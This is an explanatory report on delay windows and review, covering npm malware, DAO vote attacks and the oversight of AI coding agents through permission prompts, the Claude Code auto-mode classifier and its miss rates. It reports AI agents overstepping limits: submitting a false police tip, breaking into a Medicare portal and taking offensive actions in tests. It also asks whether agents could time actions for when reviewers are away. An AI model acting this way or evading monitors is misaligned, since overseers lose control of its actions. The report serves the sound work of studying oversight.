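Scanning companies have a better reason to keep looking than validators do. They sell subscriptions and get publicity for reporting an attack first, so a company gains more by finding malware than by leaving the work to a competitor. They also have plenty to find, whereas a rollup validator might check for years without seeing a false claim. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026.

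Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds back each new release while scanners, maintainers and volunteer testers examine it. The Debian operating system already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who never set up a cooldown, and nobody would be an unwitting tester. But without unwitting testers, a queue would depend even more than cooldowns do on scanners, maintainers and volunteers to find the malware.

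## Can an action be timed for when nobody is looking?

Scanning software can examine a new release at any hour, but most human reviewers work in the daytime and take weekends off. Someone who expects objections can try to act while the reviewers are away or busy. There is good evidence that people do this, but less evidence that it always works.

### Bad news on Fridays

The best-known research on timing concerns company earnings announcements. When a US company announces quarterly earnings that differ from analysts' forecasts, its share price should move quickly. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared 8,166 Friday announcements with 135,417 from other weekdays, all between January 1995 and June 2006. They expected investors distracted by the weekend to react less at first and catch up later.

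The immediate price response to earnings announcements was 15% weaker on Fridays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. About 60% of the total response came late for Friday announcements, compared with 40% for announcements on other days. Trading volume was also 8% lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a bad surprise.

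In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, managers who care about today's share price release bad news when many investors are distracted. Managers who care only about the long run gain nothing by this, because the long-run price is the same either way. Distraction matters more during a delay window, because a reviewer who reads a proposal after the window has closed can no longer stop it, whereas investors who read Friday's news on Tuesday can still sell.

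Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special*, argue that the weaker response to Friday announcements comes from which companies announce on Fridays. According to Vedrashko's summary of the same name (2016), they compared companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. The Friday announcers got a weaker response on those days too, for all five types of news examined, including earnings and mergers. Among the Friday announcers alone, the response on Fridays was no different from other days.

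Suppose, for illustration, that on any day of the week, good or bad news moves the share price by 5% at companies that never announce on Fridays and by 4% at companies that sometimes do. If the first group makes four-fifths of the Monday-to-Thursday announcements, the average response on those days is 4.8%, compared with 4% on Fridays. The Friday response looks 17% weaker even though the day makes no difference.

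DellaVigna and Pollet anticipated this problem. Their results held up when they adjusted for company size and how much a company's earnings surprises varied, but such adjustments can remove only the differences that researchers measure. The debate is also unsettled for earnings. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021) write in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment* that correcting for selection removes the US effect for every type of announcement except earnings. They found no Friday inattention in Australia.

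Managers may save bad news for Fridays because they believe investors pay less attention then, even if that belief is wrong. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2014) found in *Market (In) Attention and The Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* that companies released more bad news than expected on Fridays, although investors paid as much attention then as on other weekdays. Investors paid less attention after the market had closed for the day.

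The time of day may therefore matter more than the day of the week. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* that companies announce their worst earnings on Friday evenings, and that the delayed price response is largest then. Those companies were also less likely to hold a conference call, where investors could ask questions, and insiders traded in the direction of the news afterwards. The timing looks deliberate, because a company that happened to finish its accounts late on a Friday would have no particular reason to avoid questions.

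### Drug safety alerts

The FDA issues a safety alert when it learns that a drug has a new side effect, and people can be injured if doctors and patients miss the alert. *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly* (2022) describes a study by Luis Diestre and his colleagues of 441 alerts from 1999 to 2016 and the side effects that people later reported to an FDA database.

Friday was the most common day for alerts. *The Friday Effect* reports that social media users shared Friday alerts 34% less and that 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. The researchers estimate that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce drug-related side effects by 9% to 12% and drug-related deaths by 22% to 36%. Diestre thinks the FDA would do better to hold a Friday alert until the following week.

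Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday. The researchers say only that this "might not be random," which is reasonably cautious, because the FDA chooses the date and a company that lobbied in the past may never have discussed it. The lobbying result also complicates the main finding. If Friday alerts tend to concern different companies, they may also concern different drugs, and the drugs rather than the timing could explain some of the extra deaths. Michaely and colleagues raised the same objection about earnings.

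### How to tell deliberate timing from coincidence

Military attacks provide stronger evidence of intent. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares the dates of Israeli attacks on Palestinians from 2001 to 2011 with those of events that dominated US television news, such as elections and major sports competitions. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel attacked on 53.2% of the days just before such events and on 38.7% of other days. The researchers found no similar pattern in Palestinian attacks.

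Several details are hard to explain as coincidence. The attacks coincided only with events that planners could have predicted. The pattern appeared only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and bring bad publicity. It was absent for targeted killings, which the Israeli military considers too urgent to postpone. The attacks were linked to the next day's news because broadcasters tend to show funerals and interview relatives the day after an attack. In 2002, Major General Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become the military's chief of staff, said that the military scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph.

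US political events might also affect military plans for diplomatic reasons. An inauguration, for instance, brings in a president who may take a different view of the conflict. But diplomacy wouldn't explain why only heavy weapons show the pattern, or why sports would matter.

Drug regulation shows that a reviewer's schedule can produce careless approvals even if no applicant is trying to exploit it. About 20% of drug approvals come in December, more than twice what an even spread over the year would give, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. If companies were aiming for the December rush, they would file many applications in February for a regular review or in June for a faster one. A Cato Institute research brief (2021) reports that the researchers looked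 for those filing surges and found no evidence of them. They think regulators hurry to meet their own deadlines.

A similar check applies to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security advisers often warn that attackers launch it at night and on weekends, when fewer people can respond. A 40-hour office week covers only 24% of the week's 168 hours, so attacks launched at random times would fall outside office hours 76% of the time. A share well above 76% would suggest that attackers choose the time, though they may just be working office hours in a distant time zone.

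Weekends make up two-sevenths of the week, so a weekend attack is also weak evidence of deliberate timing. Hackers took almost $300 million from a cryptocurrency project over a weekend in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026), but the date alone doesn't show that they chose it. Term Finance's attacker struck early on a Sunday, after a vote that had been open for the whole working week.

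### The last 34 minutes at Compound

The attack on Compound in July 2024 was much more clearly timed. Over four months, 29 wallets had gathered more than 680,000 voting tokens, mostly through exchanges. The attackers borrowed about 118,000 of these from Compound's lending service. Forum members suspected the attackers of holding about 325,000.

The attackers' first two proposals failed, but Pahari and colleagues found that fewer people voted against each new one. The third vote closed on a weekend. Of its 682,191 votes in favor, 563,591 arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the final one came eight minutes before voting closed. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

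Those figures imply that about 118,600 votes were in favor shortly before the surge, and that opponents cast at least 632,000 votes in all. If most of the opposing votes had already been cast, a member who checked the tally an hour before closing would have seen the proposal losing by about five to one. The weekend may have kept some people away, but the falling opposition across all three votes suggests that complacency mattered more.

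Honest voters can have a reason to vote late. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models an election in which voting costs money and everyone can see the running tally. Voters who wait can avoid that cost if their side turns out not to need them. Voting early also has an advantage, because undecided people tend to join the side that is ahead. Compound's attackers gave up that advantage and hid most of their strength until opponents had almost no time to respond, so saving on fees is a poor explanation for their timing.

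The October 2026 attack on Hifi Finance may have been similar. EconoTimes reports that a blockchain researcher known as Spreek traced a "last-minute ballot" to four transfers from Tornado Cash. By Spreek's account, the attacker also created 25 million new voting tokens before users' collateral moved. The report relies on Spreek alone and doesn't give the times of the votes, so the case is much weaker evidence than Compound.

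### Counting business days

A delay can seem long enough but include almost no office hours. The table shows how many office hours a delay can contain, depending on when it starts, if reviewers work nine to five on weekdays.

| Length of delay | Fewest office hours | Most office hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 | 8 |
| 48 hours | 0 | 16 |
| 72 hours | 8 | 24 |
| 7 days | 40 | 40 |

Timing matters for DAOs whose delay after a vote lasts only one to three days. Counting the delay in business days solves the problem. A delay of two business days always includes 16 office hours, and one that starts on a Friday evening runs until Tuesday evening. US merger law has a milder rule: a waiting period that would end on a weekend or public holiday continues to the next business day.

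Counting only business days makes the wait longer and less regular. A routine change can take two extra days, or more around a holiday, and so can an urgent repair unless there is a separate emergency process. The rule is also awkward for a DAO with members around the world, since they have different holidays and it is already Saturday in Tokyo when people in California finish work on Friday. For a delay of a week or more, the rule helps little unless there is a holiday.

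### Stopping last-minute votes

Counting only business days wouldn't have helped at Compound, where the problem arose in the last half hour of the vote. One remedy is to extend a vote if it reaches its quorum (the minimum number of votes needed to pass) close to the deadline. Pahari and colleagues found that the DAOs Angle, Origin and Frax extend such votes by two days. At Compound, the proposal's opponents could have used that time to look for another 50,000 votes, while the attackers had apparently already used nearly all their tokens.

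The extension has to depend on votes in favor. If opposing votes also counted towards the quorum, the large opposition in Compound's vote could have met it early, and the late surge of support would not have triggered extra time. An extension also does not help against a proposal that reaches its quorum early and then overtakes the opposition at the end.

Yaish and colleagues point out that extensions can delay urgent decisions, such as repairs to a flaw that puts users' money at risk. Reaching a quorum can already be slow, and takes an average of 1.64 days at Compound. If voters reach the quorum late, a two-day extension follows the full voting period, however urgent the repair. Honest late voters would also trigger the extension.

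Lido, another DAO, accepts only opposing votes on the last day of voting. Under that rule, Compound's attackers would have had to reveal their votes a day before the end, giving opponents time to respond. But the rule also gives supporters of good proposals a day less to vote, and lets opponents wait until the last minute, when supporters can no longer respond. This bias towards the status quo is probably worth accepting for a proposal that could empty a treasury, but it could also block a badly needed repair.

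A DAO can also hide the tally until voting ends, as Illuvium does, so that members don't see a comfortable lead and decide not to vote. Illuvium holds its votes off the blockchain, and Pahari and colleagues warn that hidden voting could be expensive on-chain. Hiding the tally also prevents defenders from noticing that a hostile proposal is gaining support.

### Having someone there at all hours

Round-the-clock cover removes the gap at nights and weekends, but keeping one position staffed at all times takes more than four full-time people. The person on duty also needs the power to act. Someone watching the end of Compound's vote would have had 34 minutes to find enough opposing votes, and Compound had nobody with veto power to call.

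A cheaper arrangement is to let actions take effect only while reviewers are on duty. Nobody has to work at night, but every approved change that becomes ready after hours waits until morning. Organizations that sometimes need urgent repairs would still want someone on call.

### Do AI agents choose their moment?

The managers, military planners and token holders in these cases were people. The studies did not test AI systems, so they don't show whether an AI agent would also deliberately act when its reviewers were away.

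AI agents work at all hours. One that runs continuously and makes requests at a steady rate will make 76% of them outside a 40-hour work week. We should therefore expect many requests at three in the morning even from an agent that isn't trying to avoid review.

Showing that an agent deliberately timed its actions would require evidence more like that for military attacks. Investigators could check whether the agent's harmful requests fall outside staffed hours more often than its harmless ones, and whether their timing shifts when the reviewers' schedule changes. A difference alone would not establish intent, because an agent may do riskier jobs at night for ordinary reasons. For example, a company may schedule database maintenance when few customers are online.

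A reviewer's absence is a problem whatever its cause. Devin's default thirty-second wait gives a sleeping user no chance to object, even if the agent has no information about the time. Holding actions that are hard to undo until the user returns would fix this, but an agent that reaches such a step at five in the afternoon could sit idle until nine the next morning. Letting it do reversible work in the meantime would recover some of the lost time.

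## How well do people review what AI agents are about to do?

People can review an agent's work before each action, after it prepares a batch of changes, or after everything has happened. With a permission prompt, the agent stops before an action until the user allows or refuses it. With a queue, the agent prepares a set of changes for someone to check before they take effect. For example, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their proposed code changes ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With log inspection, someone reads a record of what the agent did.

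Approval prompts can stop individual bad commands, but they constantly interrupt the user. A review queue lets the reviewer see a whole change at a convenient time, but any commands the agent ran while preparing it have already taken effect. Reading logs can help people repair damage and prevent a repeat, but it can't stop the original action.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

The best published figures on approval prompts come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue," a form of alert fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%.

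As with overridden drug alerts, many of these approvals may be correct, since most commands are safe and newer models may propose fewer bad ones. Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, because they may reject a plan only to get a different feature.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer produce a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one that allowed any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

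### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

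Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why they refused so few near the start, when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage.

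The 13.6% refusal rate may not apply to ordinary work, mainly because the testers had little at stake. A programmer whose own files are at risk would probably look harder. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for hours without interruption. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how selective they were. If they refused 3% of them, as real users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were reading some of the prompts, but far too few for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

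Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode. If they keep manual approval for their riskiest jobs, those sessions would contain more harm even if manual review were just as good.

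### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. In the version that Anthropic describes, the classifier is itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. An action goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
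2. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A quick yes-or-no filter looks at the action first, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

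The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and webpages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions there. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier has to determine whether the user authorized an action as well as whether it is dangerous. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorize the agent to delete shared copies of the code. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

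Auto mode has quickly become the normal way to use Claude Code. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user has set a different mode. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode, so opening a stranger's project can't change how much review the agent's actions get.

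### How often is the automated reviewer wrong?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
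| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions that auto mode wrongly blocks from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The classifier's false alarms are much less of a burden than those that a person has to check, because the agent usually just tries another way and nobody has to read anything.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

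In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Auto mode did much worse in a stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, missing 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running and updating software systems. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because the agent made risky changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because ambiguous consent is the classifier's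 known weakness. But the gap shows that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions a test includes, so neither figure predicts what a particular user will experience.

Anthropic reports that an outside safety company, Apollo Research, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions in webpages and other material failed in all 720 attempts against Claude models running in auto mode. But these attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models with no reviewer, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

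### Predicting what the user would allow

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict how the user would answer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what personal data, such as a home address or credit card number, it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Each person's choices were fairly consistent in similar situations and often resembled other people's.

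The researchers then built a model that combines a user's earlier decisions with those of similar users. Its predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, rising to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the model was 66.9% accurate. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%.

If an agent needed 20 decisions, predicting them with 85.1% accuracy would get about three wrong, so it is more practical to automate only the confident predictions. The user would still have to answer the rest.

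The accuracy figures measure agreement with the user, but Wu and colleagues also found that participants often allowed too much or too little. A predictor that always agreed with the user would repeat those mistakes. It would therefore be most useful for matters of preference, such as whether to share a phone number with a restaurant, and much less useful for deciding whether a command might erase a database, because most Claude Code users would approve the command.

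### Moonwell: five days of delay and a wrong price

A queue of pending changes should make review easier because reviewers can examine a complete change without holding up the agent. In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell put a change through several reviews, and all of them missed a simple error.

The change was a routine upgrade to the price feeds that Moonwell uses to value its users' collateral. One feed was for cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ETH. The software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ETH to get a price of about $2,200. The new setting left out the multiplication, so the feed reported a price of $1.12.

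Rekt's *Moonwell* traces the reviews of a code change that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. GitHub's AI tool Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, and the change then passed human review. Moonwell's members approved it with 99.1% of the vote. One of Claude's contributions was a better test for negative prices, but a price of $1.12 would pass it.

The upgrade took effect on February 15, and automated traders immediately began repaying small amounts of users' debt in exchange for collateral worth far more. Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH almost to zero. But the seizures continued because correcting the price required another five-day vote and timelock. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in bad debt (loans no longer backed by enough collateral). According to MEXC, roughly 181 borrowers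 also lost a total of about $2.68 million.

When Moonwell launched on Base, one of the two blockchains involved, its process was a three-day vote followed by two 24-hour timelocks, the second on Base, which matches the five days Rekt reports for a correction. If the upgrade followed the same process, anyone could have found the error during those five days. Afterwards, the same delay kept Moonwell from fixing it. A power to pause seizures immediately would have limited the loss and been safer than letting someone change prices without a vote.

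It isn't clear that Claude wrote the faulty setting. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, a security auditor who first blamed Claude later said a senior developer could have made the same mistake. The auditor also criticized Moonwell's testing. This seems fair, because Moonwell had lost almost $3.7 million to another wrong price in November 2025. An automatic comparison with the market price would have exposed a 99.9% discount without relying on anyone's attention.

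Software developer Mikko Ohtamaa later gave the same code to Claude and asked which price source was incorrect and why. Claude could tell from the question that there was an error and roughly where to look, but nobody had told Moonwell's reviewers either of these things. Even a correct answer would therefore be weak evidence that Claude would have caught the error in an ordinary review.

### Two agent actions that went unreported for months

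Moonwell's reviewers at least had a chance to see the change before it took effect. In two other incidents from 2026, AI agents acted on outside websites immediately, and the affected organizations heard about it almost three months later. These incidents show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when people rely on logs. Because neither involved a delay window, we can't tell from them whether reviewers would have used one.

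On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled out a form there saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

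The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

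OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until a daily check the next afternoon.

| Interval | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
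|---|---|---|
| From the action to its discovery by the AI company | Not established | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to notifying the organization affected | Not established | At least 29 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

About two-thirds of the Medicare delay was late detection, and the rest was late disclosure. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to detection, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI email the agency sooner once it knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier. The delay mattered because someone else could have exploited the weakness in the portal before the agency knew about it.

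The 81 days for the Philadelphia tip include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and any time it then took to report it. We can't separate the two without knowing when Anthropic found it.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

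Anderson also describes a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. If a pause before submission depends only on the agent deciding to stop, people can't rely on having a chance to intervene. The delay window has to be built into the software that sends the form, so that the agent can't skip it.

### Should software review first?

The number of actions is the best argument for having software review them first. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had reached the open internet during security tests. At one second per transcript, a person working around the clock would have needed about 15 years to read them all. A delay window on each of those actions would have done very little unless software had first picked out the few worth reading.

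Software can also stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who can then investigate without a deadline.

An automated reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, for example when both have the same false information. In the four incidents that Anthropic's search found, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to real systems. A reviewer that read only those instructions might well have approved an attack as part of the exercise. A classifier that checks for an internet connection is less vulnerable to this error because it doesn't rely on the instructions.

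A reviewer may also share the agent's faulty judgment. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A reviewer built from the same model, or a similar one, might allow those actions.

Auto mode carries this risk because Claude models act as both agent and reviewer. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if both misjudge the same command. Anthropic's two articles on auto mode don't compare the classifier with one built from another company's model, so we can't tell how many of its misses come from weaknesses it shares with the agent. A different product can also miss errors, as Copilot did with the error in code that Claude had helped write.

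Another worry is that many people use the same reviewer. An attacker who finds a command that gets past auto mode can try it on every user with the default settings, whereas a trick that fools one inattentive person may not fool the next. But one improvement to the classifier also protects all of those users.

Human reviewers may not catch the dangerous commands that an automated check misses. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having the testers check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to 89.6%. The gain could be even smaller in practice, because people tend to check less when they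 trust an automated system.

A careful person could add much more than that, especially in judging whether the user consented to an action, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The user knows whether "clean up the PR" included permission to overwrite the project's history. Asking about every command would bring back the excessive prompts, so the software should ask only about actions that are hard to undo and that the user hasn't clearly requested. This is a better use of people's attention than having them approve file searches, although none of these studies measured how many dangerous actions people would catch this way.

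On the available evidence, automated first review is better than asking a typical user to approve every command. The case is weaker for replacing a careful reviewer where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands were doing the same kind of review, so an organization that follows this advice needs a way to make sure its reviewers read what they approve.

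## How many reviewers does a delay need?

Reviewers can only read what they approve if they have enough time. How many people that takes depends on how many items arrive each day, how long each takes to read, and how many hours a day a person can spend reading:

Reviewers needed = (items per day × minutes per item) ÷ (reviewing hours per person × 60)

Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 actions a day, each action takes ten minutes to review, and each reviewer has six hours (360 minutes) a day for reviewing. Reviewing every action would take about 278 reviewers (10,000 × 10 ÷ 360). Six reviewers would be enough if they reviewed only the 209 actions that the detector in the false-alarm example flagged (209 × 10 ÷ 360 ≈ 5.8).

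That means six people at work every day. ASCA (2014), an association of prison administrators, calculated that filling one eight-hour post seven days a week in Nevada's prisons takes 1.70 full-time employees. At that rate, six seats need about ten employees and 278 seats need about 473.

The time per item is the least certain input. Some of the best estimates come from security operations centers, where analysts check alerts about possible cyberattacks. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), first-line analysts spend about ten minutes on an alert, and second-line analysts spend up to two hours on the harder ones. If half the alerts also need a two-hour investigation, the average is 70 minutes per alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) assumes 10, 30 or 60 minutes depending on severity, with 30% of that spent on documentation. *Two Can Play That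 Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) models a center where a first look takes about 15 seconds.

| Time per item | Reviewers to read 209 flagged actions | Reviewers to read all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 278 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 834 |
| 60 minutes | 35 | 1,667 |
| 70 minutes | 41 | 1,945 |

Seven people could glance at everything, but 15 seconds is too short to work out what an unfamiliar payload does. An organization should time its own reviewers before settling on a number. Designers of security tools often overlook the time that reviewing takes. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 research systems for investigating attacks and found that only one took analysts' time into account.

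### What a longer delay can and can't fix

Five reviewers can read 180 flagged actions a day, but 209 arrive. The other 29 join a backlog, so nothing lapses at first. If the reviewers always take the oldest action first, the wait grows by about a day each week. With a seven-day delay, the first flagged action lapses on about day 50. From then on, about 29 a day lapse and, under an opt-out rule, take effect unread.

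Doubling the delay to 14 days postpones the first lapse to about day 101, but the long-run result is the same:

Share unread = 1 − (capacity ÷ arrivals) = 1 − (180 ÷ 209) = 14%

The length of the delay doesn't appear in this formula because a delay only postpones work, and these reviewers never have spare time to catch up. Under an opt-in rule nothing lapses, but the backlog grows by more than 10,000 actions a year.

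An overloaded team that reads the oldest action first also gets to actions just before their deadlines, with no time left to ask questions. It would do better to start with the actions the detector rates most suspicious, so the 14% it never reads are the ones rated least suspicious.

A longer delay does help with a temporary surge. Suppose six reviewers, who can read 216 actions a day, receive 500 flagged actions in one day. They finish that day with 284 unread and need about 1.3 more days to reach the last of them, so a two-day delay is long enough but a one-day delay is not. However, this team can normally read only seven more actions a day than arrive, so the backlog takes about 41 days to clear, and a second surge soon after the first would cause lapses. A seventh reviewer would cut the recovery to about six days.

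Surges may matter more than the usual workload. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures in security monitoring come from bursts of alerts that overwhelm analysts. An attacker can also cause a burst on purpose. In Shah and colleagues' model, based on a center they studied with the US Army Research Lab, 1,919 alerts arrive in a normal hour and analysts can inspect 1,920. When a backlog builds, a program calls in up to ten extra analysts from a limited reserve.

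Shah and colleagues trained an attacker to flood this queue with extra alerts. The attacker failed as long as it could send fewer extra alerts than the reserve could inspect. But the program could call in extra analysts only in blocks of 60 inspections, so an attacker could use up the reserve by sending a few alerts at a time. Retraining the program against this trick fixed the problem. A manager with a similar reserve should avoid calling people in for every small rise in the queue.

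### A 30-minute delay in Brazil

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has one of the strictest delay windows. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If nobody decides in time, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) simulates this system with teams of analysts of different sizes, using central bank data to set the volume of payments and fraud. The simulated alerts were enough work for about five analysts.

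| Analysts | Alerts that expired unresolved | Capacity formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 19% | 0% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% |

The simulated results are much worse than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that alerts arrive unevenly, and a 30-minute delay is too short for analysts to leave work from a busy hour until a quiet one. The analysts also take the oldest alert first, so once they fall behind they probably keep starting cases that expire before they finish. The formula therefore gives the minimum number of analysts, and a short delay needs more than that.

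Scheduling also made a large difference. With the same number of analyst hours, 52% of alerts expired when shifts were spread evenly over the day, but only 2% expired when shifts matched the arrival of alerts. A delay of a day or more would achieve part of this reduction without rescheduling, because the night shift could read the afternoon's alerts.

Zeimarani and colleagues also tested an adjustable rule that sends fewer payments to review when the queue is long. With three analysts, 12% of alerts expired under this rule, compared with 77% under the fixed rule. But fraud victims lost almost the same share of their money, 31% and 32%, presumably because the adjustable rule let more fraud through without an alert. A manager can reduce the share of alerts that expire by flagging fewer payments, so that share alone is a poor measure of whether a team is large enough.

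All these results depend on assumptions about the analysts, such as a median of six minutes per case, for which the researchers found no public data.

### When busy reviewers speed up

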